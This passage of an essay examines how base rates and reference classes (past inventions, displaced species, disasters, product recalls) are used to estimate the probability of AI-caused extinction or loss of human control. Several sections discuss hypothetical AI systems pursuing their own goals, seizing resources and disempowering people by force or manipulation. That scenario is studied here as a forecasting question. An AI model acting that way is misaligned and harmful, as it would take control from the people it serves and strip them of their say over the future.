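Averaging the three estimates, with weights, gives the 3.94% in the survey. The last column doesn't need a prior. It shows how high the true rate r could be and still leave a 1% chance of so clean a record, which means solving

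$$(1-r)^n = 0.01$$

With nine cases, r is about 40%.

The first two rows cover the same inventions, so the eightfold gap between 5% and 0.61% comes entirely from the choice of what counts as one case. For example, no fact about explosives determines whether dynamite is a separate case from gunpowder.

More strangely, the formula's estimate rises as precedents become scarcer, even if the forecaster has learned nothing bad about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens were frightening enough to compare with AI. Then n is 2 and the estimate rises to one in six. If the forecaster decides that nothing was frightening enough, n is 0 and the estimate is one half. That last figure comes from the prior, and someone who denies that past inventions resemble AI has no reason to accept it.

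*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticises a closely related method for the same reason. Laplace's rule uses the prior Beta(1, 1), so it also gives an event a 50% chance of happening at the first opportunity. The proposed remedy is a lower starting probability, based on common sense or another reference class. With Beta(0.01, 0.99), which starts at 1%, nine harmless categories give an estimate of 0.1% instead of 5%, and 81 harmless inventions give about 0.01%.

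Freitas-Groff accepts most of this. He expects the estimate to be too high because it starts at even odds and ignores everything else we know, such as that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He therefore suggests treating it as something like an upper bound. This seems right if past inventions resemble AI, but if they don't, their clean record can't set an upper bound on the danger from AI.

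*A toy model for technological existential risk* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of humanity drawing balls blindly from an urn. White balls are fairly harmless technologies and black ones cause extinction, and so far no black ball has come out. That record is evidence about the next draw, assuming we are still drawing blindly from the same urn. But people worry about AI because of particular things they know about it, for example that it could copy itself and make plans, so they are not drawing blindly.

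### Today's AI and ordinary products

Current AI systems look like a natural reference class, but the data are poor. In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from the number of deaths in a database of AI incidents. He counted at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone, and fewer than ten on most reasonable definitions.

Extending such a short series to eight billion deaths requires choosing a curve, and the choice determines the answer. A normal curve falls so fast at the extremes that it gives a probability of zero. A Pareto curve, which makes enormous events less rare than a normal curve does, gives a probability as high as about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit to the data. Freitas-Groff calls the class uninformative about extinction, which seems right. The systems in the database were also far weaker than superhuman AI, so even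 a curve that fitted perfectly would describe only the risk from weaker systems.

Product defects have the opposite problem, because the data are plentiful but it is unclear which defect should count as a catastrophe. Among the things he counted are:

- car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years (58.5%), or recall for a defect that could kill someone (8.2%)
- new drugs with a safety problem after they reach the market (32%), or that leave the market because of one (1.35%)
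- meat recalled, by weight (0.02%)

At the other extreme, he puts the chance of dying from recalled meat at about two in ten billion. One argument for the class is that superhuman AI will probably be a product, and companies sell products with serious faults. But most recalled cars never hurt anyone. Recalls also become more common when a society cares more about safety, so a high rate can reflect caution. The 2.29% average mixes rates of annoying faults with rates of fatal ones, so it can't be read as the chance of either.

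### Why control comes out so much higher than extinction

Freitas-Groff combined the reference classes in several ways, giving the most weight to species, less to known threats and far less to the others. The resulting estimates of the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. Their average is about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on the kind of average.

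He separately estimated the share of resources now available to humans that AI might come to control. The estimate ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. He based it on four kinds of evidence.

The first is the power of governments and companies. Government spending in the United States is about 44% of the economy, and companies hold over half of the world's assets. Freitas-Groff's average for such organisations is 40%. He halves this for the fifty-year figure because AI may gain power no faster than they did. One objection is that organisations consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly and get something back. A company's assets belong to its shareholders, and it isn't clear that the company has taken anything from them.

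For species, he takes measures such as the share of land that humans use (about half) and divides them by the number of apes or primates, as before. This gives an average of 6%. He also extends forecasts of automation, a method he calls naive, which gives AI about 30% of the economy after fifty years. He estimates that a major invention has about a 14% chance of transforming the world as thoroughly as writing or the industrial revolution did.

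The last of these helps explain why the second range is so much higher. Inventions have transformed the world several times but have never ended it. With the same prior as before, one recorded case makes the estimate three times what it would be with none, and three cases make it seven times as high. Control also comes in degrees, so a species or government that takes a tenth of what there is adds to the average, whereas extinction counts only if nobody is left.

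However, the first range is a probability, while the second is mostly an expected share. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to run a fifth of the economy on people's instructions, which might be good. It could also mean a one in five chance that AI runs everything against people's wishes. Freitas-Groff points out that control in this broad sense might improve human prospects.

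So nobody should quote "5% to 60%" as the probability of an AI catastrophe. He thinks the combined risk of extinction and permanent disempowerment should lie between the two ranges, and that a world where people survive but AI holds them back by force or manipulation could be about ten times as likely as extinction. This is plausible, but it is a judgement, because he has no class of cases in which people permanently lost control of their future.

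### Other attempts

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted disasters instead of inventions or species. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (2023), he lists 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every fifty years. All of them were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that kill 10% are about ten times rarer, which implies a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years, and Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points to that for AI.

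He also has a good answer to the complaint that the present is too different from the past. He argues that base rates help to show what is new. AI being a technology shouldn't worry us much by itself, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a disaster on this scale. But past disasters and extinctions tended to involve things that copy themselves, such as germs, or that coordinate in groups, such as armies, and AI can do both.

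He draws a useful lesson from species in a similar way. Most new predators don't wipe out their prey, because they starve when the prey becomes scarce, but humans could wipe out one animal because they could live on others. By the same logic, an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would be less dangerous than one that didn't.

His 10 points for AI are a personal judgement, though, and the figures concern disasters that most people survive. If events that kill everyone were ten times rarer again, they would happen about once every 5,000 years, and our species would almost certainly not have lasted 200,000 years. Beyond some size, disasters must therefore become rarer faster than this pattern implies, and the record of smaller disasters doesn't show what that size is.

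Freitas-Groff expected to update the survey, but the working copy has the same summary figures, and no other researcher appears to have revised them since then. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review updates the evidence on known threats but does not turn it into a base rate for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no precedents or close analogies for AI, so it uses illustrative scenarios instead of a base rate and declines to predict which is right. For comparison, it reports that, as of March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100.

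### What a high or low estimate has to assume

Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and non-academic. He warns that deciding what to include and how to weight it unavoidably involves intuition, and he invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet. He regards the resulting numbers as priors that people should adjust in light of more specific arguments about AI.

He also claims, more modestly, that the survey shows which comparison an estimate has to rest on. Only one comparison, the effect of humans on the megafauna, gives a probability of extinction well above a third. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must either believe that AI would be to us as we were to mammoths, or have an argument about AI strong enough to justify an estimate far above those from every other class. Someone who puts the risk below 1 in 10,000 has to treat AI much like an asteroid, and explain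 why a capable agent would be no better at killing people than an asteroid is.

This claim survives most objections to the individual figures because it doesn't depend on how he weighted them. It also gives people who disagree something definite to discuss. But it doesn't show which comparison is right, and the reasons for preferring one (such as that AI pursues goals, or that people get to design it) come from the inside view.

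He draws two further conclusions from the spread. The first is that extinction is probably less than 50% likely, given how many alarming inventions people have lived through. The second is that concern about AI doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, since several of the classes give figures of a few per cent. The second conclusion is less well supported. The invention figure falls to about 0.1% or less with a lower starting point, and the defect figure hardly concerns extinction, so the conclusion depends mostly on the species comparison.

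## The case that novelty weakens base rates but leaves probability standing

The wide spread in Freitas-Groff's figures reflects a difficulty that Alan Hájek argued in 2007 is completely general. Philosophers usually treat this difficulty, the reference class problem, as a flaw in frequentism, and many consider it fatal. Hájek replied that the main rival theories of probability have the problem too, apart from some versions that avoid it by being largely uninformative. If he is right, critics who call AI a special case have to show that it has the problem much more severely than other subjects do, not just that it has the problem.

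### The same problem in five theories

Frequentists face the problem most directly. Von Mises defined probability only for a "collective", a long series of similar cases in which the share with some outcome settles at a stable value. An insurer can treat its records of forty-year-old men as a collective, and their death rate is then a property of the whole series, not of any one man. The position is consistent, but it gives each man no probability of his own death to use when he decides whether to buy insurance.

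In the classical theory, due mainly to Laplace, the probability of an event is the fraction of equally possible cases in which it occurs. But people can divide the same possibilities into cases in different ways. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, the next cube has a one in two chance of having sides no longer than half a metre. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is one in four. If every volume is equally likely, it is one in eight.

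On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim. John Smith's being thirty strongly supports the claim that he will survive the year, and his having cancer counts against it, so someone has to decide which evidence to use. Using all of it is good advice, but the answer can still depend on the language used to describe the evidence. Before anyone has drawn a marble from a bag, a simple rule that gives each description an equal chance puts the probability of red at one in two if the language has only "red" and "not red", but one in three if it has "red", "blue" and "green".

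Karl Popper proposed the propensity theory to make sense of the probabilities of single events. It treats a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. If the set-up is just a coin toss, the tendency to land heads is one half. If the set-up also includes the exact force and spin, the tendency may be close to zero or one. So to get a probability, we have to choose a description of the set-up, which amounts to choosing a reference class.

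Subjectivists identify probabilities with credences, and most want credences to match known frequencies or chances where possible. Devanesan describes a woman from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack. She may have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each of these puts her in a class with a different rate. A doctor who tries to match his credence to the frequency still has to choose which of these rates to use.

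### What it costs to escape

Some theories of probability do avoid the reference class problem. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The usual argument for this requirement is that someone who violates it should be willing to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, and also 99% sure that it won't, should be willing to pay 99p for each of two tickets, one that pays £1 if it explodes and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer is certain to lose 98p.

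If the same person lowers the second credence to 1%, nobody can construct such a trap. As Devanesan points out, a 99% credence that the sun will explode tomorrow is then acceptable by de Finetti's standard, whatever the evidence. That credence requires no reference class, but nobody should base decisions on it.

A propensity theorist can avoid the reference class problem in a different way, by saying that each event has its own chance, which depends on the complete state of the world beforehand. This may be true, but nobody ever knows the complete state of the world.

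Hájek calls accounts like these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. His dilemma is that a theory can tell people what to expect in a particular case only if it relies on a description of the case that they can use, but different descriptions give different answers.

### Making all probability conditional

Hájek's remedy is to stop looking for a probability that belongs to an event regardless of how we describe it. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as

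$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

so the unconditional probabilities on the right have to come first. Hájek reverses the order and treats conditional probability as basic. Smith's three survival rates then don't conflict, because one is his chance given his age, another his chance given where he lives and the third his chance given his cancer. Asking for Smith's probability of survival without any condition is like asking how far away London is without saying from where.

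Hájek thinks this disposes of the metaphysical problem, which is about which figure is really Smith's. He concedes that a practical problem remains, because Smith's insurer still has to charge a single premium. (He also doubts that weighting the conflicting sources would solve it.)

The remedy helps clarify disputes over figures like Hubinger's. One forecaster might put extinction at 10% if companies carry on as they are, and another at 2% if governments limit how fast companies can develop AI, without disagreeing. But most people want to know how likely catastrophe is given everything we know about AI. Hájek's account allows that question to have an answer but doesn't supply it.

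### How much this helps with AI

Hájek argues that no event belongs to a single correct reference class, which makes it hard to maintain that AI catastrophe alone has no probability for that reason.

The argument is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that every forecast has the problem to some degree. The problem can still be mild for car accidents and severe for AI. Hájek also doesn't supply a number, and if coherence is the only requirement, a credence of 99% in extinction is as acceptable as one in a billion.

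Devanesan also gives the critics some support. Suppose a patient takes two drugs, and doctors know what each does alone but not how they interact. The effects might add up, cancel out or cause harm. Devanesan concludes that no credence would then be rational, because no procedure produces one. Superhuman AI is similar because it would be both an invention and a more capable newcomer, and nobody has seen how those two features combine.

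This conclusion seems too strong. A doctor treating that patient tonight has to decide whether to stop one of the drugs, and can't decide sensibly without some view of how likely harm is. Devanesan also accepts that people form reasonably accurate credences from several sources all the time, and says we couldn't safely step out of the front door otherwise. It's more accurate to say that the doctor's credence is poorly supported and should change quickly once someone studies the combination.

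### The asteroid that nobody has seen

Gold's complaint that nobody has observed an AI extinction also applies to human extinction by asteroid. Yet Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid or comet wiping out humanity in the next century at around one in a million, and few people call such figures meaningless.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong post, calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The asteroid risk qualifies because astronomers have plenty of data besides extinctions, and these data lead them to nearly the same estimate of the impact rate whatever they believed beforehand.

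Suppose two astronomers disagree tenfold about how often rocks of a certain size hit the Earth. One starts as if there had been one impact in a given period, and the other as if there had been ten in the same period. After both have recorded a thousand more impacts, their totals are 1,001 and 1,010, so their estimates differ by less than 1%. If they had recorded none, they would still disagree tenfold.

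The post supports putting numbers on uncertainty in general, but argues that the numbers for unprecedented catastrophes, such as one caused by AI, aren't canonical. Its example is Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both written about the danger for many years but start from different pictures of what building superhuman AI would be like, and more data don't settle which picture to use.

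Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the asteroid estimate also relies on physics. The example therefore shows only that an event that has never happened can have a well-founded probability if something reliable connects it to events that have happened. Nobody has found a connection that reliable between AI catastrophe and past events.

Estimating the probability of extinction by asteroid takes judgement about people as well as physics, because whether everyone would starve after a large impact depends on food stores, what people could still grow and how governments behaved. Astronomers can tolerate this uncertainty because extinction by asteroid can't be more likely than a large impact, and they know that large impacts are rare. The equivalent upper limit for AI is the chance that someone builds superhuman AI, which is far too high to show that catastrophe is unlikely, so the AI estimate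 depends much more on judgement about people.

### Putting numbers on one-off events

People also give probabilities to one-off events without any physics to support the numbers. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends this practice, starting with ordinary language. A team of experts might usefully report that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. The same phrase would apply to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though the three aren't equally unlikely. Alexander sees percentages as a more precise vocabulary for expressing these differences.

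Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting platform Metaculus, made a similar point in a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She cited an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted common expressions of likelihood very differently. Words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use about the risk from AI, leave readers to guess how small a risk the writer means.

Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose mistakes. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack that relies on AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance, and now raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The worrier had given it an 80% chance, and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

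The worrier's figures are coherent, but the sceptic's aren't. If there was a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk beforehand must have been at least

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000, which is ten times what the sceptic said. (Hickman calls the change tenfold, so she may have meant the sceptic to start at one in ten thousand, which would be coherent.) Nobody could have found this error if the sceptic had only said that the risk had gone from tiny to small.

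Her real-world example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, one news outlet wrote that Russia probably wouldn't invade, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another outlet said flatly that Russia wouldn't invade. The average forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were clearer than the commentary and moved in the right direction, although one success proves little. The forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border, and they learned the outcome within weeks.

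### What a single number leaves out

Gold and Shendruk object that a percentage makes a guess sound like expert knowledge. Alexander replies that a probability isn't meant to show how much the person giving it knows. We would give heads a 50% chance for a fair coin, and also for a coin we suspect is biased if we have no idea which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

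This is correct but incomplete, because the amount of evidence behind a probability also determines how much it should change later. Suppose each coin lands heads three times in a row. The fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. For the coin of unknown bias, if we thought every bias equally likely at the start, the chance is now 80%. A credence about AI is more like the one for the coin of unknown bias. Someone can reasonably hold it, but a little new evidence might change it a lot. Novelty can weaken base rates in this sense without ruling out probabilities. Alexander largely agrees, and says that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings.

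Alexander's argument from successful forecasters is less convincing. Suppose Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Alexander points out that this number has properties that 38% lacks. Events the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader would make better decisions by relying on it. He sees no reason to deny that such a number is a probability, but offers to call it a "shmrobability" if that would satisfy his critics.

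He then puts his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%. But nobody has shown that this number has any of the properties that made 17% special. Good forecasters don't all arrive at similar figures for AI.

Alexander also writes that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. In their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Chugg and Masrani (2024) call this idea insane and explain that they aren't defending frequentism. The cube factory shows the problem with the 50% figure, which depends on how the possibilities are divided. An even split between AI destroying humanity and not destroying it gives 50%. But if the second possibility is divided into AI taking control and leaving people alive, and AI doing neither, an even split gives destruction a one in three chance.

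Alexander doesn't need the 50% figure, though, because his main point is that nobody is that ignorant. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low prior. We also know that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so we can't treat AI as a typical technology. Both points are sensible, but they don't establish how much more dangerous AI is, so two people could accept everything in his essay and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

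### The Challenger comparison

Sometimes people have to decide before anyone can produce a better estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had made seals in the booster rockets fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous, and their managers at first agreed. The managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

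Nobody had run large statistical trials of the Space Shuttle. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price argues that AI differs from the shuttle only in degree, because risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement.

The difference in degree is large, however. The shuttles had already flown 24 times without losing a crew, so they had a reference class of their own. The formula that Freitas-Groff uses for inventions gives a 1 in 50 chance of disaster on the next flight after 24 safe ones. Even a forecaster who knew nothing about seals could have seen that the record was far too short to support an estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Superhuman AI has no track record. The engineers had also designed the part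 that worried them, and Price concedes that nobody has such clear-cut expertise about AI.

Price also argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. We can apply the limit without a precise probability, because we need only judge whether the risk is above or below it. Even the lowest average in Freitas-Groff's survey, about 1 in 18,500 over fifty years, is hundreds of times higher, although a risk per flight is hardly comparable to a risk over half a century of AI.

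One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a bad enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has justified those probabilities, so Price's answer will persuade only readers who already give the figures some weight.

Price wants strong evidence from people who dismiss the danger, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want it from people who would restrict AI. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court would rather let some guilty people go than convict the innocent. Funding safety research seems closer to the emergency room, and banning a product closer to the court, so a poorly supported probability might justify the research but not the ban.

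### Gowers's uncertainty

In October 2026, Gowers described thinking about the risk without a base rate or a settled figure. Until recently, Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI, but had thought much less about AI and knew that many very intelligent people disagreed. Gowers sorts the arguments into layers, with people's first objections at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and replies to those replies above that. In early 2025, Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers now places this objection in the bottom layer, and thinks that anyone who relies on a bottom-layer argument needs an answer to the standard reply.

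This method suits a new kind of event because people can test an argument about an AI's goals without past cases to count. But it has no rule for how much a good reply should change their credence, or for when they have gone through enough layers of argument to stop.

Gowers nevertheless joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, because the stakes are high and it is unclear how worried people should be. Joining a panel is a small commitment that makes sense at almost any non-negligible credence. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute, gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, partly because he was very worried about extinction. Gowers admits he avoided the subject because he feared reaching a figure like 30% within five years, which would have made it hard to justify not doing a great deal about it.

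## Reference-class tennis and whether a choice of class can be defended

Gowers could weigh arguments about AI without choosing a reference class. Anyone who starts from a base rate has to choose a class, and people tend to choose one that suits what they already believe. When both sides of a debate do this, they play reference-class tennis, each answering the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. If nobody can defend one choice over another, the critics are right to call base rates for AI arbitrary.

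### Where the term comes from

In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on an email list about whether anyone could take an outside view of when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that an outside view needs past cases that are almost repetitions of the new one, and that AI had none. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) proposed using all predictions of events that the forecaster called unlike anything before them as the reference class. Someone could then count how many of those events happened and how long they took.

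It is hard to argue that AI falls outside this class, because calling it unprecedented puts it there. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what the count would show before anyone made it. He asked why one shouldn't instead count predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

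The name "reference-class tennis" appears in Yudkowsky (2010), *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which compares three classes. A LessWrong user called taw had dismissed the idea of a sudden leap to superhuman AI because it resembles other beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which, according to taw, had failed. Hanson's class was four jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The number of human hunters doubled about every 230,000 years and the number of farmers about every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that the next economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play reference-class tennis, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, which suggest that predictions of gradual change will look far too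 cautious.

He complained that people will be able to defend whichever class turns out to fit. If AI transforms everything overnight, they will say it was like the origin of life, and if nothing happens, they will say it was like a failed prophecy. A reference page on LessWrong describes a similar stalemate between someone who compares the internet with agriculture and someone who compares it with television. Both can claim to be taking the outside view, and the page offers no way to end the dispute except for one of them to quit the argument.

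Yudkowsky also objected to people using the outside view to end a discussion. Doing so makes sense for a student's essays, which are so alike that he compares them to balls from the same barrel, but this doesn't show that AI forecasters would do better to stop listening to arguments.

In the comments, Hanson denied trying to stop anyone and described the two views as ends of a continuum. Outside views tend to describe cases by surface features that have proved useful before, while inside views rely on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to say what a concept like "self-improving" leaves out, and how well other people had done when they relied on it. His request for a track record is reasonable, but the four jumps in growth he relied on don't provide much of one either.

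Manheim argues in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that people need a model of the world before they can choose a reference class. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might look up North Korean men of his age, and a political scientist might look up dictators. Narrowing the class to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme leaves only Kim. For AI, Manheim guessed that Hanson would choose supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI has since left that class, so a class can go out of date before the event it is supposed to predict.

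The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has urged people to stop saying "outside view". He found that they used it for reference classes, but also for trend lines, expert opinion and the feeling that something sounds like science fiction. He worried that people were trusting these other methods more because reference classes had a good record on ordinary questions. Defenders of the term answer that trend lines and expert surveys are statistical reasoning too, and that most people still do too little of it. Tetlock, whose research both sides cite, calls the division between inside and outside views "blurry on close inspection" in *Interview with Prof Tetlock on epistemic modesty, predicting catastrophic risks, AI*. Dropping the phrase would make disputes clearer, but a forecaster who says "reference class" instead still has to explain why they chose that class.

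### An exchange about AI

Suppose Anna thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and Ben doesn't. Anna starts with past technologies, because people invent and sell AI too. Humanity has survived gunpowder, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, so she expects it to survive AI.

Ben objects that none of those inventions could make plans. He thinks superhuman AI would be dangerous because of its intelligence, so he chooses species that met a more intelligent one, such as mammoths, as his reference class.

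Anna answers that mammoths had no say in what humans were like, whereas people will design AI to be useful to them. She switches to animals that people have bred for their own purposes and points out that dogs and horses have never taken over.

Ben says that dogs are easy to control because they are less intelligent than their breeders, and that superhuman AI would reverse this. He looks for servants who were stronger than their masters and finds the Mamluks, soldiers whom Egypt's rulers had bought as slaves. They overthrew the sultan in 1250 and ruled for more than two centuries.

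Anna complains that Ben picked a famous coup and ignored the armies that stayed loyal. She then cites predictions of the end of the world, all of which have been wrong. Ben replies that nobody would be alive to cite a correct one.

Most of these objections are fair. Each new class fixes the fault the other side just found but introduces a different fault. But Anna never chooses a class that suggests danger and Ben never chooses one that suggests safety, so they are probably choosing classes to fit conclusions they already hold.

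Their objections are more useful than their classes. They disagree about causal questions, namely whether AI will make plans, whether designers can control what it aims for, and whether people can control something more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky would rather argue about causes directly and settle for vague predictions, which avoids reference-class tennis. But Anna could then make Hanson's complaint that people who reason this way are often badly wrong and rarely notice.

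### Rules for choosing a class

One possible rule is that the cases in a class should share the mechanism that would produce the outcome in the new case. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, argues that reference-class tennis stops once people can explain why the past cases turned out as they did. His example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a government rewards schools for better test scores, the schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Because we understand why this happens, we can tell where it won't. A central bank can safely try to raise GDP by changing interest rates, since a shoe factory would gain nothing by faking its sales to influence the bank.

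The species class shares part of the mechanism that worries Ben, because humans took land and food that other animals needed, but no animal designed the humans who displaced it. Past technologies involve a different mechanism, in which someone misuses a powerful tool or has an accident with it. That makes them a fair class for the risk that a terrorist will use AI to design a disease, but a poor one for the risk that an AI will pursue goals of its own.

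So this rule recommends different classes for different routes to catastrophe, which is some progress. It can't settle the whole exchange, because Anna doubts that AI will have goals of its own, and will not accept a class that Ben chose on that assumption. People can also disagree about whether a mechanism is shared. Armstrong thinks Hanson's jumps in growth have separate local causes and may form a pattern by coincidence. A commenter replied that changes in how innovations spread might explain the last three. (Armstrong does allow people to rely on a long, well-documented trend such as Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, without knowing its cause.)

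A second rule, from Yudkowsky's complaint in 2005, requires forecasters to fix the class before they know the outcomes. Neither class meets it, since everyone who proposes them already knows that the mammoths died and that humanity survived gunpowder. A forecaster could partly repair the species class by first writing down which cases count, such as every predatory mammal that people brought to an island in the nineteenth century, and then looking up what happened to the birds. This doesn't work for inventions, because everyone already knows that humanity survived them all. Deciding in advance what counts as one invention would still help, since that choice alone changes the estimate a great deal.

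It is worse to choose cases for a class because of how they turned out. A class of species that humans wiped out would have an extinction rate of 100%, while a class of all the species that humans have encountered would include rats, pigeons and crows, which have done well. The class of megafauna is somewhere in between, because it can include the large animals that survived, but people choose it partly because so many large animals died out.

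With past technologies, the selection is unintentional. Ben's reply about prophecies applies to inventions too. Survivors will always find that no past invention caused human extinction, however dangerous inventions are, and philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence. The species class avoids the problem because people can observe the extinction of other animals. So does the technologies class when the catastrophe is permanent loss of control, since people could live through that and write about it. The absence of any such case is therefore better evidence than the absence of human extinction.

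The strictest rule, which underlies Yudkowsky's barrel example, is that the new case should resemble the members of the class as closely as they resemble one another. The species class clearly fails this test, because the arrival of humans in Australia was far more like their arrival in America than either was like a company building an AI.

Past technologies seem to do better, but only because they differ so much from one another. Dynamite and engineered viruses have so little in common that AI hardly stands out beside them. By this standard, a forecaster could improve the class by adding bridges and vaccines, even though its members would then have even less in common. The forecaster also still has to decide which features matter, because if we compare only whether things pursue goals, dynamite and viruses are alike and AI may be different.

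Together, the rules eliminate Ben's coup, because he chose it for its outcome, and Anna's prophecies of extinction, because one that came true could never appear on her list. They weaken the case for using species or past technologies but eliminate neither, and the better choice between them depends on which kind of catastrophe the forecaster has in mind.

### The Greek exit from the euro

Yudkowsky's strict rule would also forbid much of what good forecasters do. In 2011, Tetlock recruited a team of ordinary people for a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored. The New York Times' *Predicting the Future Is Possible. ‘Superforecasters’ Know How* reports that one question was whether Greece would leave the eurozone within six months. No country had ever left, so there was no reference class of earlier exits to use.

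A forecaster can still give a reason for each of the three looser classes that Tetlock suggested for the 2015 Greek crisis. Failed negotiations were relevant because Greece and its creditors might not agree, withdrawals from international agreements because the Greek government might prefer leaving to accepting the creditors' terms, and forced currency conversions because Greek banks might run out of euros. There is no reason to expect the three classes to have the same base rate, and a forecaster who wanted a particular answer could choose among them as freely as Anna and Ben do.

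Greece kept the euro, but that doesn't show which class was best, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. But forecasters in a tournament answer hundreds of questions, and those who habitually choose poor classes lose points. They can defend a choice by showing that similar choices have worked before. Nobody can yet do that for superhuman AI, and success on questions like the Greek one may not carry over to it. Still, AI resembles tournament questions in having several loosely fitting classes, which is enough to show that novelty alone doesn't make a choice of class worthless.

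### Letting statistics choose

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, looks for a more objective rule for American courts, where opposing lawyers also argue for the reference classes that favor their side. Suppose a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, so that her risk before the spill looks low. The company's lawyer points out that she smokes. A jury would easily reject an irrelevant class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but neither lawyer will propose one.

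Cheng argues that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data, while a very wiggly curve will fit the quirks of this group of students and predict the next group badly. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the wiggly curve.

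Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two faults. A common one, the Akaike information criterion, gives each model the score

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where k is the number of quantities that the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The lowest score is best, so an extra quantity has to improve the fit enough to justify itself.

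Suppose 10 of 50 smokers developed cancer, as did 6 of 50 non-smokers. A model that treats all 100 people as one class needs only one cancer rate and scores 89.9, where lower is better. A model with separate rates for smokers and non-smokers fits the data better but scores 90.7, so the formula selects the single class. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, the single class scores 881.3 and the separate classes score 871.3, so the formula selects the separate classes.

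Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the best possible model, so the method can only rank the classes that people propose. That is enough for a court, which only has to decide which side's class is better. It should also be enough for Anna and Ben, who each propose one class at a time.

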